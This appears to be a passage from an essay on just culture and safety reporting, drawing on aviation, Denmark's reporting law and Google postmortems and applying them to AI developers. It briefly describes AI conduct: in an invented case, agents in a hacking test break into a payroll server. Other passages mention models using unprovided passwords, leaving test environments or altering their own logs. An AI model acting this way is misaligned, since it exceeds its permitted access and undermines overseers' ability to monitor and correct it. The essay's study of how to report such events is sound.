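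Punishing every knowing violation has a different drawback. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly because of habits that had spread among the staff. Marx expects that if the airline punished every such violation, employees would claim they had followed the procedure, so the airline would never learn about the habits.

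Marx reports that many organizations trying to learn from mistakes now discipline only reckless or knowingly unsafe acts. Critics object that this removes a deterrent to carelessness. Marx quotes an argument from a commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, that fear of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, replies that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors, not from making them.

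Marx cites large reductions in accidents in aviation and industry as evidence for leniency, but both also rewarded safe behavior, so the reductions don't show whether leniency caused them. The argument for deterrence is stronger for failures that will come to light anyway, such as plane crashes, and weak for a harmless login that only one engineer has seen.

### Who draws the line

Dekker also objects to the idea that a company can simply define the line and apply it. Reason's test depends on whether someone knowingly violated safe procedures and whether training was deficient. Dekker argues that answering these questions only requires more judgments. Staff often have to adapt a procedure to get the work done, and training that one investigator calls deficient may be better than the industry's standard. He concludes that who draws the line matters more than where it is.

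One of his examples is a British surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. People could equally have asked how the country checks the skills of foreign surgeons, or why the hospital gave him medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors, and a criminal trial does little to answer either question.

Dekker's argument has limits, since forging initials is hard to describe as innocent. But it applies well to AI developers, which have few settled standards for what a careful engineer does when a model behaves strangely.

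Reports can fall sharply when prosecutors decide which mistakes to punish. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop because another plane was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. According to Moxon, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, the controllers were found "not to be devoid of blame" but received no punishment. Dekker cites a 50 percent drop in incident reports after the prosecution. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but the drop probably reflects less reporting rather than a sudden halving of mistakes.

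People may also destroy evidence or stop recording it. After a fatal crash in New Zealand in 1995, investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, and pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. AI engineers could similarly keep fewer logs if they expected the company to use those logs against them.

An engineer's manager is a poor judge of her conduct after an incident, because the manager may have set the deadline that led her to take a shortcut. Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the chain of command handle the aftermath, and that people who do the same job help decide what happens to their colleague. Peers know which shortcuts are normal, though they may excuse a dangerous one because they take it too.

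### Reports that go to NASA instead of the regulator

Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has avoided part of this problem by having another agency receive reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish her.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a pilot's safety report. The pilot's name is on a detachable strip, which NASA can use to contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA promises not to seek the pilot's identity or use the report against her. These protections don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with names included.

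The FAA may still learn about the mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it waives any fine or license suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
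- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver works like insurance. Suppose a pilot thinks the FAA has a 20 percent chance of discovering her mistake, and a suspension would do her 30 units of harm on the scale used earlier. Filing a report reduces her expected harm by 6 (0.2 × 30). Reporting itself brings almost no penalty, because the FAA never sees her name. She therefore has a selfish reason to report, even if she doubts that anyone will fix the problem.

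The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, which excludes many shortcuts. AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, by lawyers who advise pilots, describes this condition as a possible complication. Marx reports that at least one US airline traced more than half of its pilot errors to knowing violations of policy. A pilot who deliberately skipped a step can still report it confidentially, but she gets no waiver if the FAA finds out.

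By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports. This shows that people trust and use it, but not what share of mistakes they report. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protections and to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry. Having a trusted organization receive the reports was evidently not enough for a similar NASA program for railroads, which has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they considered it ineffective.

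### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law but kept the regulator as the recipient of reports.

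Denmark's new system started that August. It required aviation staff to report safety problems, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecution on the basis of a report. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to the United Nations aviation agency, describes the first two years. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent. The regulator also began receiving many air traffic control reports of a kind that staff had not submitted before.

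Denmark changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from protecting reporters and how much from making it illegal not to report. Some of the increase was probably a recovery from the earlier fall. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75 percent rise would have brought them back to only about 88 percent of that level. Denmark's experience is still good evidence that disclosing reports can discourage people from filing them, and that a regulator can successfully collect reports if the law limits what it may do with them.

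A system that welcomes every report could receive too many trivial ones. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002, about ten a day, and a specialist read each one. That was manageable for a small country. *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish regulator Traficom, describes it as a sign of a healthy system when most reports are about minor events.

Reports of minor incidents can also reveal a pattern. Danish analysts noticed many cases in which a plane might have entered a runway without permission, and began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded runway incursions by private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may have led people to report more incursions at first. The later fall probably reflects safer flying, since total reports of all kinds did not fall sharply.

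### What victims can expect

Confidentiality can also keep information from people with a legitimate claim to it. Dekker warns that stronger protection for reporters may prevent patients and their families from learning what happened. Aviation limits this conflict by leaving accidents out of the protected systems, so most of what stays confidential has no victim. Denmark's 2001 rules covered only events that had not become accidents or official "incidents", and NASA passes on accident reports with names attached.

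AI failures are harder to divide in this way because a victim may not know that anything happened. In the earlier insurance example, the company rejected a customer because of an invented claim, and she needs to know that. The company could tell her what went wrong and reverse the decision without naming the analyst who reported the mistake.

Marx argues that companies should keep compensation separate from discipline. In New Zealand, for example, a public scheme compensates patients for medical injuries, while the criminal courts deal with reckless clinicians. Dekker's book *Just Culture* goes further and proposes asking who was hurt, what they need and who has to meet that need. Some victims will still want the person responsible to be punished, and a just culture will disappoint them if that person made an honest mistake.

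### Blameless postmortems at Google

Software companies often review failures through a blameless postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that should prevent it from happening again. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the company's approach, in which the writer assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The writer still identifies the actions that led to the failure but does not accuse anyone.

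Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, emergency action by the engineer on call, a long repair or a monitoring failure. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request one. Senior engineers check whether the draft examines the causes in enough depth and gives the planned fixes the right priority. The team then shares the finished postmortem widely inside the company.

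Google also rewards good conduct after a failure. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how a change he had made took down a critical service for four minutes. Two colleagues had given him small bonuses for reversing it quickly, and the audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded him. Staff could see that admitting a mistake had not hurt his standing. But the outage was short and he had handled it well, so it was easy to be generous.

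Google says its postmortems have reduced outages but gives no data. Users usually notice an outage, so engineers seldom have to decide whether to reveal it. The invented login caused no outage, lost no data and needed no repair, so it might not meet any of the usual triggers for a postmortem. An AI developer would need to add triggers, such as a model using a password that nobody gave it.

Because people writing a postmortem assume that everyone involved had good intentions, it is also unsuitable for judging someone who forged a record. A company needs a separate process for such cases and should tell staff when it applies. Otherwise, staff may suspect that managers will use an honest postmortem as evidence against them.

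Blameless reviews can also hide executives' decisions. If an executive ignored a warning in order to meet a deadline, a review that mentions only a software fault leaves out the most important cause. The writer can avoid this by recording who received the warning, what they decided and why, without proposing a penalty. Executives should get the same protection for honest mistakes as engineers, or they will have a reason to hide them.

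### Why companies cannot install a safety culture

Organizations can adopt any of these methods in name only. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality* describes a health system that taught 350 leaders to classify behavior as error, at-risk or reckless in a single eight-hour session. The patient safety organization ECRI warns in *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* that leaders often define these terms correctly while their personnel policies still punish people unfairly.

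In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety culture develops from people's experience of power, incentives and earlier decisions, and that a company can't install one like software. A culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but this works only if the organization has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Similarly, appointing an official critic has little effect if that person lacks independence, information or influence over decisions.

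Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on past disasters, which show how warnings failed but not how often similar warnings succeeded elsewhere. Formal rules can still help, as when Denmark increased reporting by changing a law without waiting for attitudes to change. Rules seem most likely to help when they change what happens after someone speaks up. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing in advance that certain concerns will be decisive, so that people do not have to argue about each one.

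### An engineer and an ambiguous alert

An invented case shows how a just-culture test might work at an AI developer. An engineer is on call at 2 a.m. when she gets an alert that agents in a hacking test are scanning the company's network. Scanning is one of the skills the test measures. She spends ten minutes on the alert, decides the agents are doing their task and lets the test continue. By morning the agents have broken into the payroll server.

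She chose to let the test continue, but she did not intend the break-in. The right response depends on the other circumstances that night.

| Additional facts | Likely judgment | Response to the engineer | Change at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the alert, and nobody had warned her | Honest error, or a reasonable decision that turned out badly | Support her and ask for a full account | Write a rule and make the alert clearer |
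| A clear rule required a pause, but nobody had taught it to her | Honest error | Train her | Train everyone who goes on call |
| She knew the rule, but her team usually ignored it because most alerts were false | At-risk behavior | Coach her without a penalty | Reduce false alerts and find out who else ignores them |
| She knew the rule, and a colleague had warned her that day that the same pattern had preceded a break-in | Reckless, if she understood the warning and continued anyway | Discipline her | Require a second person to approve continuing |
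| Her manager had heard the warning, did not pass it on and told her to continue because of the launch | Honest error by her, possible recklessness by the manager | Protect her and investigate the manager | Let on-call staff stop a test without the manager's approval |

Even when a rule is clear, the company has to make it practical to follow before it can fairly punish people for breaking it. If the whole team ignores the rule, punishing one engineer will teach the others to hide that they ignore it too, and the next person on call will face the same flood of false alerts.

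An earlier warning matters only if she received and understood it. A message in a channel with hundreds of unread posts is weak evidence that she knew about the danger, while a conversation an hour before the alert is much stronger.

Pressure from a manager can also reduce an engineer's responsibility without removing it. If she knew about the earlier break-in too, she should have objected or called someone more senior. But an engineer who risks her job by stopping a test has less freedom than the manager who can move the deadline. The company should judge the manager and any executive who set the schedule by the same standard. An executive who read a detailed warning and dismissed it may have known much more about the risk than an engineer who saw one alert.

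The company should judge her conduct after the failure separately. If she deletes the alert to hide her decision, the company should punish the deletion, even if it would have forgiven the decision. This keeps the penalty for concealment (C) higher than the penalty for reporting (R).

The response should also be the same as if the agents had found nothing of value. To reduce hindsight bias, someone could give reviewers who have not heard the outcome a description of the case that ends with her decision. News of a serious incident spreads quickly, so this would work best for near misses.

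Dekker's objection still applies, because people can disagree about what she understood. A manager who wants to protect the launch may call her reckless for a decision her teammates consider normal. The company could ask on-call engineers from another team and members of its safety staff to decide, and exclude anyone responsible for the schedule. Outsiders cannot apply this test to the June 2026 decision by OpenAI's on-call staff, because OpenAI has not published what rules and warnings they had.

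### What an AI reporting system would need

AI researchers have proposed reporting systems that borrow from aviation. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends mandatory reports for certain incidents, a voluntary channel for others and a way for the public to report. An independent body would receive the reports, and a separate agency would investigate serious incidents. Wei and Heim suggest that governments and industry groups consider accepting reports of near misses from employees, users and others. They also note a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

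Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI as of July 2026. OpenAI's disclosure framework accepts reports of harmless failures, but the company decides what to do with them.

There is also still no agreed definition of an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy-oriented definitions require that harm has already happened, while broader ones include near misses. A pilot can check her altitude against the one she was assigned, but an engineer may not know whether a model that found its own way around an obstacle has failed.

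A confidential reporting system could start by listing a few specific events, such as a model using a password nobody gave it, leaving its test environment or changing its own logs. Engineers could report these without proving that the model was misaligned or that anyone was in danger. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so the system would also need an open category.

A voluntary reporting system for AI would need a recipient that engineers and companies trust. Bills in the US Congress have proposed creating or exploring such a system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. Like NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, it does not regulate the industry. But removing names would protect AI engineers less than pilots. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual training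 run could identify the company and perhaps the small team that worked on it. If the recipient removed enough detail to prevent this, other developers might learn little from the report.

The waiver is the hardest feature to copy. A pilot values it because the FAA can suspend her license, but AI engineers do not need a license. In the earlier calculation, the waiver saved the pilot an expected 6, but it would save an engineer nothing if the regulator could not punish her. Regulators could instead reduce an AI company's penalty if it had promptly reported related near misses. This would give the company a reason to report but would not protect its staff.

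The engineer mainly has to fear her employer and colleagues, so the employer would have to promise not to discipline her over a report or try to identify her. Companies may refuse, as most railroads declined to join NASA's program. The FAA runs some other aviation reporting programs with labor unions, but Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions, so most engineers have nobody to negotiate such a promise for them. If a private organization received the reports, the employer would also have to exempt them from its confidentiality rules. Otherwise, it could treat a report of a near miss as a leak.
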